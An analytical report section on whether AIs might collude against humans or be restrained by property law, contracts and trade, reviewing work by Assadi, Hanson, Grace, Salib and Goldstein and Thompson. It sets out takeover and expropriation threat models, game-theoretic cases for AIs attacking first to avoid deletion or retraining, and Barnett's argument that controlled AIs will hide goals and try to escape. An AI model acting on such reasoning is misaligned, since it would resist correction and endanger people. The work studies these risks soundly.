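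Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the successful ones became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended up cooperating. When they had only partial information, more of it generally led to more cooperation. AIs might therefore gain from reading each other long before they could do it perfectly, and developers who want to stop AIs colluding could try to limit what the AIs learn about each other. Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by abandoning it alone, so transparency made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

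Existing AI models can read simple programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models would probably score higher. But these were short programs written by people, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast such code with "opaque neural weights". *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that a party can modify its code after another party has inspected it.

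Even an AI that intends to keep a promise may be bad at keeping it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace. Larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, even someone they hadn't made it to. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. These faults look fixable, since the models did better when they had a rule about who could release a promise and a record of each promise's status.

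AIs could fall back on reputation to enforce rules among themselves, as people do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this works only if agents have lasting identities, because otherwise an agent that cheats can come back under a new one.

The most promising recent method works without mind reading, and people could use it too. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000 and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent works inside a sealed system called the Airlock. For every action, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even when the agent is hostile,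 provided the Airlock works as described.

This weakens the claim that humans could never tell an honest proposal from a swindle. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is very hard, so the family can rely on a small proof checker without understanding the agent. The family still has to express what it wants accurately in the contract, and a much cleverer partner might find a gap in a badly written one. The method also covers only actions that pass through the Airlock, and so far it handles only one agent under one contract. It could hold an AI to a budget, but enforcing a promise never to attack would require control over every weapon and machine the AI might use.

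Some conflicts would also remain unresolved even with better verification. Assadi observes that private information and commitment problems can prevent agreements even between fully rational parties. For example, an AI might be strong because it has found a flaw in a rival's defences. It can't prove its strength without revealing the flaw, which the rival would then repair. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that agreements to disclose information on certain conditions can help. It also cites a finding that agents able to simulate one another may be worse off, because simulation makes new kinds of threat possible.

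These difficulties make AIs less likely to act as one, but do much less to protect humans, because AIs could exclude people without trusting one another completely. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments that were rivals and sometimes enemies agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African government took part. The European governments did this through ordinary diplomacy, but they needed a shared idea of who counted as a party to the agreement.

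### Where coalitions would divide

Assadi doubts that AIs would see humans as the natural group to exclude. Most divisions between groups, even natural ones, don't lead to war. Humans and AIs might instead form coalitions together, or AIs might form rival coalitions once humans were obsolete. Assadi does not rule out "AI nationalist ideologies", and warns that denying rights to AIs would make the line between them and humans more obvious. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

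Filan suggested that the rules might instead protect only those who do useful work, which would include even fairly weak AIs but not humans. Assadi replied that the weak AIs would expect to become obsolete too and would fear being excluded next. That fear could delay such an arrangement, but it would be weaker in AIs that expected upgrades to keep them useful.

Hanson asked in a 1994 essay, which he quotes in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. Part of his answer is that the two groups are thoroughly mixed, so "some of their best friends are tall people". Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or segregated classes. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he therefore recommends making the division between humans and robots less salient, and keeping the peace between the two groups with the same institutions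 that keep it within each.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace explains why a clear division between humans and AIs would be dangerous. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported and punished. An obvious dividing line makes this easier by giving the majority a focal point. It also makes the robbery look like a special case, "a good stopping point on a slippery slope", so the robbers have less reason to worry that they will be next. She thinks a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures would blur the line.

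The line between humans and AIs is clearer than the one between short and tall people. AIs run on chips and can be copied, and the law generally doesn't recognise them as persons. But the methods of trust described above might produce groups narrower than all AIs. CliqueBot would defect against a different AI program as readily as against a human. If AIs found it easiest to trust copies of themselves, or models from the same company, they might form several groups hostile to one another. Some might want human allies, provided people still had something to offer, such as land, machines or legal authority. Others might divide human property among themselves.

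A group of AIs might also protect humans by punishing any AI that robbed them. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a game in which one player has all the power and decides whether to split a sum with the other or keep it. Players take turns being powerful, and each publishes its strategy in plain language. A language model reads both strategies and works out what the powerful player would do.

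One of the nine strategies, called Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from anyone who would exploit harmless players. With the payoffs that Glass chose, each player that followed Chivalry reduced an exploiter's payoff by about as much as the exploiter gained from robbing five harmless players. Another strategy takes from harmless players because they are also generous to exploiters. Glass found that either norm could keep the other players cooperating, but only Chivalry penalized exploiting the harmless.

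One AI society might therefore treat an AI that robbed humans as a thief, while another might see the robbery as no different from a farmer collecting eggs. But the game makes protection look easier than it would be, because a player that punishes an exploiter keeps the whole sum. An AI that cut off a useful trading partner for robbing humans would lose the trade, so it would have to think that protecting people, or the rule that covered them, was worth the loss.

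## The case that shared property law would protect humans

If AI did all the work, humans would be in something like the position of retired people today, who produce little and own a good deal that younger people could easily take. Robin Hanson drew this comparison in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, which asked readers to imagine choosing a country to move to. Those who planned to work would look for a place where people valued their skills, while those who planned to retire would care more about low prices, good company and safety from theft. Hanson thought nobody would choose a country by how its inhabitants answered a survey about their values.

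Hanson thought people should judge future robots in much the same way. While robots are not much more capable than humans, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are far more capable, people will have few skills to sell and will mostly need robots to respect their property. Hanson expected people to live comfortably on their "retirement income", provided the robots applied the same law to humans as to each other.

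In a follow-up post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explained why nobody robs retirees now. Organising the robbery would take a lot of effort, so there would have to be enough victims to make it worthwhile. Success would make the next robbery easier to organise, so everyone else would have more to fear. Retirees would also hear about the plan early, and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

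But Katja Grace points out in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* that the safety of the elderly is poor evidence for the power of law, because people also love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. A better test would be whether law protects people the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks it usually gives even them some protection, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

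Property law also protects only what people own. Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today could support many descendants if property stays secure, because interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence. But people whose only asset was their labour would depend on relatives, charity or tax-funded support once AI could do their work more cheaply, even if AIs respected property.

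### Why 49 states leave Alaska alone

Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, which refers readers to Hanson's post, develops the argument much further. Assadi would give rights only to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across situations, and he thinks current models lack this consistency. Those AIs could refuse tasks, earn wages, sign contracts, and own land or shares. People could still own companies, land and data centres, but not those AIs. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal but expect AIs to want human labour, whereas Assadi's argument would apply even if no AI wanted to hire people.

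Assadi's main example is Alaska, where he values all property not owned by the federal government at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the other states hold back mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next. People work and invest less when they expect to lose what they earn, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

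The arithmetic supports him in this case. A trillion dollars shared among all Americans comes to about $3,000 each. American households own well over $100 trillion, so if the seizure reduced the value of everything else they own by 1%, the robbers would lose more than they gained.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for AIs. Suppose all property is worth 100 and humans own 60 of it. Leaving aside losses from fighting, AIs would gain by seizing the 60 only if the resulting distrust destroyed less than 60% of the total value. If humans owned only 2, AIs would be worse off after a seizure if distrust destroyed more than 2%. Property law therefore protects humans best when they own a small share of a rich economy. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property, but there could be a dangerous period when they were already strong enough to take everything and humans still owned most of it.

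The test also depends on how much distrust a seizure would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect almost none. Assadi expects a great deal, and his main evidence comes from Russia.

### What happened under War Communism

Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, banned most private trade and took grain from peasants by force, policies now known as War Communism. In his AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi said industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds.

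Economic historians broadly confirm this. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922*, give these estimates for the territory of the later Soviet Union, as percentages of the 1913 level:

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 44 | 49 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 |
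| National income | 82 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 38 |

Large-scale industry did fall by more than 80%, and industry as a whole by about 75%. Agriculture fell by about half, although this figure covers more than grain. Money wages fell to 4% of their pre-war value, much further than Assadi said, but factories were also paying workers in goods. In 1917, national income was already 18% below its 1913 level, so some of the decline came before the Bolsheviks took power.

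Russia was also fighting a civil war, which could have caused the collapse by itself. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, found that output fell fastest before the fighting was at its worst. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918. Between 1917 and 1919, the area peasants sowed fell by 20% in provinces that saw fighting and by 12% in provinces that saw none. Harrison and Markevich conclude that the Bolsheviks' policies, including widespread confiscation, were probably the first cause of the disruption, but note that the question still awaits a definitive study. The government also temporarily lost control of Ukraine, which had grown two-fifths of the country's grain, and terrible weather made the famine of 1921 worse.

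Even if confiscation was the main cause, the collapse is weaker evidence for Assadi's argument than it looks. The government took surplus grain from the peasants who grew it and gave them almost nothing in return, so they stopped growing it. AIs that robbed humans who did no work would take nothing from the producers, so the same collapse would follow only if the producers feared they would be robbed too.

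There is better evidence in how the confiscations spread to people who might have felt safe in 1917 because they weren't aristocrats. The confiscations began with the estates of the aristocracy and the treasures of the church. Peasant communities that took over the estates often took the land of independent peasant farmers as well. Officials sent to take grain from rich peasants ended up taking it from ordinary ones. The state seized large-scale industry in June 1918, and by November 1920 it had extended public ownership to workshops with one or two workers.

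Russia's recovery complicates this argument. In 1921 the government let peasants and small traders sell their goods again, and by 1927–28 national income was almost 10% higher than in 1913, according to Markevich and Harrison. The aristocrats never got their estates back. An economy can apparently recover after one group is robbed of everything, as long as the people who do the work believe the robbery is over. The peasants were wrong to believe this, because Stalin soon began seizing their grain again, but they believed it long enough for the economy to recover. AIs that robbed humans could be similarly confident that they wouldn't be robbed next, and might have better reason to be.

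### Owners who no longer work

Assadi therefore needs a reason why working AIs would identify with humans who don't work. In the AXRP interview he describes three grades of AI, from A, the weakest, through B to C, the best. All three do useful work, and humans do none. If the B and C AIs robbed humans, the A AIs would see that they were the weakest group left.

Filan suggested a rule protecting only those who do useful work, which would spare the A AIs. Assadi replied that they would become obsolete too. Suppose an A AI has spent years keeping accounts and has put its wages into shares. When better AIs take over the accounting, it will own property but do no work, like the humans. A rule that lets workers rob non-workers is bad for "anyone who's planning to retire at some point". The B AIs would have the same problem a little later.

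The arrangement resembles a pension scheme in which each generation of workers supports the one before because it expects the next to support it. If everybody knew which generation would be the last, that generation would refuse to pay because it would get nothing back. The generation before it would foresee this and refuse too, and so would every generation before that. If the C AIs knew that nothing would ever replace them, the protection of humans could fail in the same way.

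Assadi answered that AI progress may continue for a very long time, so no grade of AI could be sure it was the last. Even after technical progress ended, fashions would still change, and an AI that was perfect for making rubber bracelets during one craze might be no good at making the next popular product. He also considered what would happen if the best AIs knew they were safe. Filan imagined them as 60% of the workforce, with weaker AIs as the other 40%. If the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages, and the robbery might not be worth the trouble.

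Filan pointed out that the best AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centres, leaving nothing to steal. He also doubted that anyone would want a huge model for simple, repetitive jobs, so the best AIs might have to rebuild the small ones they had just killed. The threat of sabotage is speculative, and Filan expects valuable computers to become harder to break. But if Assadi is right about small models, the best AIs would hold back because they needed the weaker ones. Humans would then be safe only for as long as the weaker AIs were useful and felt threatened by attacks on humans.

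Fear of a bad precedent also has a free-rider problem. All the A AIs may be better off if nobody ever robs a non-worker, but a single A AI that joins the robbery gets its share immediately and makes the precedent only slightly worse. Human behaviour towards animals is not encouraging. Filan observed that most people who work on AI risk are still not vegetarian, though many of them think AIs may one day treat humans as humans treat animals. Fear of a bad precedent probably needs to be backed by the kind of law Grace describes, which punishes individual robbers.

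### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on there being many grades of AI, and enough continuing progress that most of them fear being replaced. Humans and AIs must also start out under the same law. Assadi thinks this is likely if progress is gradual, because AIs that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others will have to work with people for a while. They would accumulate property under human law, and would still be using some later form of that law once human labour was obsolete.

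A sudden leap in AI capability would break this chain, because an AI that could do everything by itself would have no trading partners to frighten. Assadi gives only a 5–10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without needing many more chips.

The case also depends on AIs not hating humans. Assadi accepts that humans probably couldn't bargain with an AI that had a serial killer's goals, but thinks an AI that just wanted paperclips could earn money and buy them. Filan raised the possibility that training AIs on human values makes hatred more likely, because an AI with random goals would probably have no special feelings about humans. Assadi found this plausible but didn't believe it, partly because he thinks alignment is working. He did worry that models might absorb common human hostilities, such as hostility to China, which could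 make a large war more likely.

Assadi's main concession is that expropriation is more likely if a sharply separate and extremely powerful AI society suddenly meets the human one. He bases this on cases such as the destruction of the Tasmanians and the removal of the Cherokees. In the AXRP interview, he also warns of a well-coordinated society of AIs that quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy and doesn't depend on it. This is very close to this report's definition of a separate AI society. His proposal is therefore best understood as a way to stop such a society from forming, since by his own account it would offer much less protection against one that already existed.

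He expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose property. Filan worried that small thefts might spread. If each AI had a 0.5% chance of robbing people, and the first robbery gave the others less reason to hold back, the system might not last long. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would rob people is about 63%. Assadi agreed that the risk of thefts spreading was "somewhat concerning" but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

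Assadi, when asked, put the risk of an outcome such as extinction or human slavery at about 5–10% if AIs get property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't. He hesitated over the figure and gave no calculation. Much of the remaining risk in his estimate comes from a single AI racing ahead of everyone, a problem he says property rights can't solve. By his estimate, the proposal would remove only about half of the danger. Someone who thought a single AI was likely to leap ahead suddenly would expect it to remove a much smaller share.

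Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells leading AI labs simulated tasks for training their models, so he has a commercial interest in AI development continuing. That doesn't affect whether his reasoning about Alaska is right, but it is a reason for some caution about an estimate that rests on his personal judgement.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Property rights would also change what companies want to build. Assadi argues that a company whose AIs could keep their wages would recover its training costs only if the AIs chose to hand over some of the money, so it would have a strong commercial reason to build AIs that wanted to share their wages. He thinks fear of rebellion wouldn't be enough of a motive, because a company that mistreats its AIs gets all the profit while everybody shares the risk. After Nat Turner's slave revolt in 1831, someone in Virginia made the same complaint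 about slaveholders, comparing slavery to keeping a tiger farm.

Filan suspected that the proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development, since few companies would spend large sums to create a worker who could leave. Assadi accepted that it might work as a pause if alignment proved hard. He also suggested a compromise in which the company would own a share of each AI's earnings. Filan also doubted that property rights would add much, because a company able to make AIs give away their wages could probably make them do whatever else it wanted. Assadi replied that later generations of AI may drift from the first generation's values, and that people will want a property system in place before that happens.

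Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, makes a related case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AIs that can plan and act independently to arrive before AIs that could overpower humanity, and he expects some of them to have goals their makers didn't intend. If people can modify or shut down these AIs whenever they reveal such goals, the AIs will have good reason to hide them and may try to escape. People will respond with tighter controls, which will give the AIs more reason to deceive. Barnett would let such AIs own property, make contracts and pursue their goals openly. He would combine this with some controls and not grant every right an AI asked for. If alignment turned out to be easy, he thinks people would lose little from the policy, because friendly AIs could donate their income to them.

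A commenter replied that this is like ending burglary by giving burglars the money. The commenter argued that an AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it can own property, and more still if it also steals or evades taxes, so it will look for ways to break the law wherever the limits are set. Barnett answered that people with very different goals mostly live together in peace, and cited Fearon's work on war to argue that conflict comes more from failures to bargain than from differences in values. Barnett also argued that an AI with roughly human abilities would risk imprisonment or deactivation if it turned to crime, so trade would usually get it more paperclips.

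The commenter thought Barnett relied too much on human psychology. Most people rarely consider elaborate deceptions because they badly want to fit in, and AIs might not share this trait. The commenter imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. The commenter argued that bargaining wouldn't help, because an AI that demanded payment to drop its plan would be committing extortion, and once people had paid, the same AI or another could soon demand more.

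If this AI lost everything when caught, it would have a 60% chance of doubling its wealth and a 40% chance of losing it all, which would leave it 20% richer on average. Giving it more property would not change its decision, because the prize grows with its wealth, but raising the chance of detection above 50% would. Property deters an AI when the prize is a fixed sum, since an AI with large savings would be risking more than it could win. Barnett's proposal could therefore prevent much ordinary theft and fraud, but it would still need police who could catch AIs at least as clever as themselves.

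Property rights would also let AIs buy chips, robots and power stations, and if enough AIs did so, they could become economically self-sufficient sooner. Whether that made humans safer would depend on whether those AIs still had human shareholders, customers and co-owners by the time they could manage without humans.

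## The case that trade would pay better than violence

Assadi's case for property rights would hold even if no AI wanted to hire a person. Two other arguments for peace assume instead that people will keep producing things AIs want. Both conclude that AIs with no concern for human welfare might still gain more by dealing with people than by destroying them.

### Why both sides would attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Salib and Goldstein (2026), considers AIs of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with people's. Under present law, such an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shared 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shared 80%, and the police would help if the AI resisted. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack first. The company would keep the benefits of the replacement but share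 the risk of a fight with everyone else.

The article models this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. For humans, shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
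|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs expect humans to ignore them, attacking brings 5,000 and ignoring brings 3,000. If they expect an attack, attacking brings 1,000 and ignoring brings nothing. Attacking is better either way, so it is a dominant strategy. The same is true for humans, so this is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

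The numbers are invented, but their order reflects the assumptions that an attacker can seize a lot, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. If each side did better by leaving a peaceful opponent alone than by attacking it, the two could live in peace without new laws, provided they trusted each other.

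Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't change the game. An AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose.

### A right not to be harmed

A more obvious remedy is a law against deleting AIs or changing their goals without their consent, though companies could still make AIs work for them all the time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under this law an AI that obeyed while humans exploited it would get 1,500 instead of nothing, and the humans would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI would then get more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by rebelling, and humans would get more by exploiting AIs than the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone, so neither side would start a war.

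But this works only if a one-sided attack brings humans more than 4,000. They would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion, and keep more than 3,000 for themselves to make exploitation worthwhile. If the attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both conditions. Humans would also have a reason not to treat AIs better, because if they stopped exploiting AIs and left them alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

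AIs would also have good reason to doubt that the law would last. Every improvement in their treatment would require humans to give something up, so humans would always be tempted to repeal the law. The temptation would grow if humans saw AIs getting stronger and thought this was their last chance to win.

### Many small bargains

A contract can make both sides richer, so each has less reason to regret it. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would survive a successful attack to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, so Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can now.

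In the model, each exchange earns each side 3. Attacking a peaceful partner earns 5,000 but ends the trading. Trade is therefore the better choice if it lasts at least 1,667 exchanges, by which point each side has earned 5,001.

This calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. If an AI discounts too much, no number of extra rounds is enough, although the article says that including discounting would generally just mean more rounds. For example, if each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them would be worth only 3,000, which is short of the 5,000 needed. The discount has to be below 0.06% per exchange, which is nearly 20% a year if exchanges are daily but only about 0.7% a year if they are monthly. A small risk that AIs will stop needing people has the same effect as discounting, so trade has to be frequent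 or valuable, and likely to last.

The model also assumes that an attacker forfeits whatever it has already earned from trade. In a three-round version in the article's appendix, each exchange earns a player 4, and attacking a peaceful partner leaves the attacker with a total of 10. After two exchanges a player has 8, so it does better to trade again and finish with 12 than to attack. But if it could keep the 8 when it attacked, it would finish with 18. Some earnings would be hard to lose in a war. For example, an AI that had used its computing time to find prime numbers would presumably keep them.

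An AI that could keep its past earnings would weigh the gains from an attack only against the gains from future trade. If it expected people's work to become worthless in ten years, it would have more reason to attack as that date approached, and humans would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires trade with no fixed end date.

Even with contracts, a player that expects an attack does better by attacking, so contracts make peace possible but don't guarantee it. The article suggests that the law could help as a focal point, and that humans should grant these rights early, while they could still make AIs work for nothing. By giving up something valuable, humans would show that they meant to cooperate.

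The main risk is that AIs would use their earnings to become strong enough to win a war easily. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could then delay a war from a time when humans might have survived it to a time when they would certainly lose. They would deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep secrets, and would heavily penalise AIs that gathered weapons. They think an AI that is already strong enough to win easily and needs nothing from people would kill us whether or not it had rights.

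### How bargaining fails

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's account of war to humans and AIs and gives several reasons to expect bargaining to fail.

The two sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 20. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 from fighting, and no division of the territory can give both that much. Goldstein thinks this kind of mistake is especially likely because nobody has fought such a war before and tests of AI ability don't translate into odds of victory. People who think of AIs as tools may also assume that humans can't lose.

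Another problem is that AIs would be getting stronger. Suppose the two sides will divide 100 a year for ten years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of this income. Humans have a 70% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now would give them an expected 56 a year, or 560 in all. If they wait, AIs could expect 64 a year from a war next year and wouldn't accept less, so humans could get at most 36 a year from then on. Even if the AIs let them have all 100 in the first year, humans would get at most 424 in total. They would therefore attack now, although both sides would do better with a lasting deal if the AIs could commit to it.

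Sudden jumps in ability make this worse, because they leave less time to adjust the bargain. Compromising over power itself is also hard, because a concession such as AIs accepting an off switch, or humans letting AIs improve themselves a little, weakens the side that makes it in every later negotiation.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Armies sometimes spare cities and civilians because the enemy could retaliate against their own. AIs might have no cities or civilians, and their data centres might stand in the middle of human cities. He considers giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, as one remedy, so that both sides would have a border to respect. That might help contain a war, but it would also create the clear division between humans and AIs that Hanson wants to avoid. Goldstein's suggestion of giving AIs a national identity within existing states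 fits better with Hanson's advice.

### Work for people when AIs are better at everything

The argument for contracts works only if people have something to sell. AIs might buy land, minerals or computers from them, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this would work only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. In the long run, the argument depends on human labour.

They expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every valuable task, but argue that people could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that people would give up less than AIs by doing them. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because she can earn $500 in that half-hour.

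Suppose an AI's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and it is short of computer chips. An hour of chip time is worth 100 to it. Repairing a server by steering a robot would take half an hour of chip time, worth 50. A person would take ten hours to do the same repair, so the AI would gain by hiring them for anything less than 5 an hour. If the AI got ten times better at finding primes and no better at repairs, it could pay up to 50 an hour. This is why Salib and Goldstein think a more capable AI might have more to gain from trade with people.

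The argument works only if people don't use up what the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. Suppose energy is scarce, a robot uses 1 unit to make a repair, and a person uses 3 units to stay alive while doing the same job. Hiring the person would then waste 2 units. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion, and be short of chips instead.

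They also suggest keeping people useful with brain implants, which might let people do new kinds of work, or with laws that stop AIs from getting better at jobs that people do well. Such laws would make AIs poorer than they could be, which would give AIs another reason to want to be rid of human law.

### Three ways to restrain a much stronger AI

Thompson assumes people have fewer protections. The AI in these models is superintelligent, cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which people produce. It buys the zinc if governments can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then considers three cases in which the AI is too strong to punish, each meant to be worse for people than the last.

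In the first case there are several equally strong AIs, each with its own territory, and people can move some of their production from one to another. The local AI can take all the zinc, or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay. Suppose that taking everything would bring 100 this year but only 20 in each later year, because people would leave, while skimming would bring 60 every year. An AI that cared only about this year would take everything, while one that cared about the future as much as the present would skim. In general, the AI skims if

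*δ(S − s) ≥ S − T*

where *S* is what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* is what it gets in each later year, *T* is what it gets each year by skimming, and *δ* is how much it values zinc next year compared with zinc now. With these numbers, it skims if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. The case also requires the rival AIs to treat newcomers better than the local AI would, which they might not do if they colluded.

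In the second case people have nowhere to go, but taking everything would still reduce what they produce later. The same condition applies, with tax in place of skimming. Thompson compares a patient AI to a rational autocrat, or to a slave-owner who pays for his slaves' food and medical care because healthy slaves produce more. This case therefore gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but not to give them any power.

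Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could live indefinitely. But whether trade would pay better than theft also depends on how fast the AI could grow what it stole. If it could double its wealth every year by building machines, 100 units of zinc now would be worth as much to it as 200 next year, however long it expected to live. In a faster-growing economy, even an AI that cared greatly about the distant future could do better by taking everything now and investing it.

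In the third case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to care what people produce later. It would take any large surplus, so people make only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and people then produce it. Thompson adapts this idea from research on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa.

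The AI pays if it values the zinc it will receive later more than anything else it could do. Suppose zinc received now would be worth 60 to it, and ignoring people would be worth 30. The AI then pays if waiting reduces the zinc's value by less than half. Otherwise it leaves people alone to live at subsistence.

Thompson says that human welfare gets worse with each case, but the payoffs in the models show a different pattern:

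| Case | If the AI is patient | If the AI is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs | People lose a little every year | People lose everything once, then flee and lose somewhat more each year than under skimming |
| One AI with a long-term stake | People pay tax every year | People lose everything, every year |
| One AI with no long-term stake | People receive full payment | People live at subsistence, undisturbed |

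People do best in the last case, which is supposed to be the worst. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them as much as it would if governments could still punish theft. This result is too optimistic, because an AI strong enough to take anything could probably force people to work without paying them. It could also seize the zinc mine, and if it had its own mining machines, people could not stop it by refusing to dig.

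### Wages too low to live on

Thompson also appeals to comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want people's output, so both arguments depend on it. Comparative advantage implies that hiring a person is worthwhile at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

In the server repair example, the AI would pay up to 5 an hour because chip time was scarce. But an AI short of chips would make more of them. If it could replace the half-hour of chip time for 1 unit of energy and materials, it would pay at most 1 for the repair, which comes to 0.1 per hour of work. If food and shelter cost 1 an hour, the repairer would starve despite having a comparative advantage in repairs. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

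The AI might not need its best chips for the repair. Choosing between finding primes and steering a robot is hard only if both use the same scarce hardware, and a capable AI could design a simple repair machine that ran on a cheap processor. Salib and Goldstein point out elsewhere in their article that most ordinary computing doesn't use advanced AI chips. They meant that people could manage without such chips, but a repair robot might too.

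People would also be risky to employ. Suppose hiring a person saves an AI 10 on each repair, but one person in a hundred deliberately does 2,000 worth of damage. The AI would lose an average of 20 per repair to sabotage, more than the 10 it saves, so it would be better off doing the work itself. It might reduce this risk by watching its workers closely, but that would use up some of the saving.

A different objection is that AIs could replace people with better trading partners. *AGI & War* describes a hypothetical country that conquers its neighbour and fills it with copies of its own AIs. If this worked, an AI that attacked people in Salib and Goldstein's game would get 5,000 and then earn 3 a round from the replacements, while peaceful trade would bring only the 3 a round. Attacking would be better no matter how patient the AI was, unless building the replacements used up more than the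 5,000. But the AI could also build the replacements on empty land and keep trading with people, so the strength of this objection depends partly on how scarce land and energy are.

These objections are strongest in the long run. While chips are scarce and robots are clumsy, people could earn good wages from AIs, and a few decades of peaceful trade would be valuable. But AIs that expected these wages to fall would also expect the benefits of peace to fall.

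### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the comparison supports the case for trade. In Grace's view, ants could do many things that people would gladly pay for, but we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them for doing it. Grace therefore thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing to offer and people could simply take it if they did, is broadly wrong.

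Even a very simple deal with ants would help both sides. If people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, the ants would avoid poison and the people would avoid the trouble of killing them. On this view, the main obstacle to such a trade is communication, and AIs and humans can already talk to each other. Grace allows that ants may also lack the concepts, memory or lasting identity needed to keep a promise.

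Those other obstacles may matter more than language. Even an ant colony that understood an offer of honey for staying out of the kitchen might well return a week later. People can keep promises to one another, but AIs that made thousands of decisions a second might want partners who could work at that speed. People's slowness probably wouldn't matter for simple jobs such as repairing a server, but explaining a complicated job to a person might take longer than doing it.

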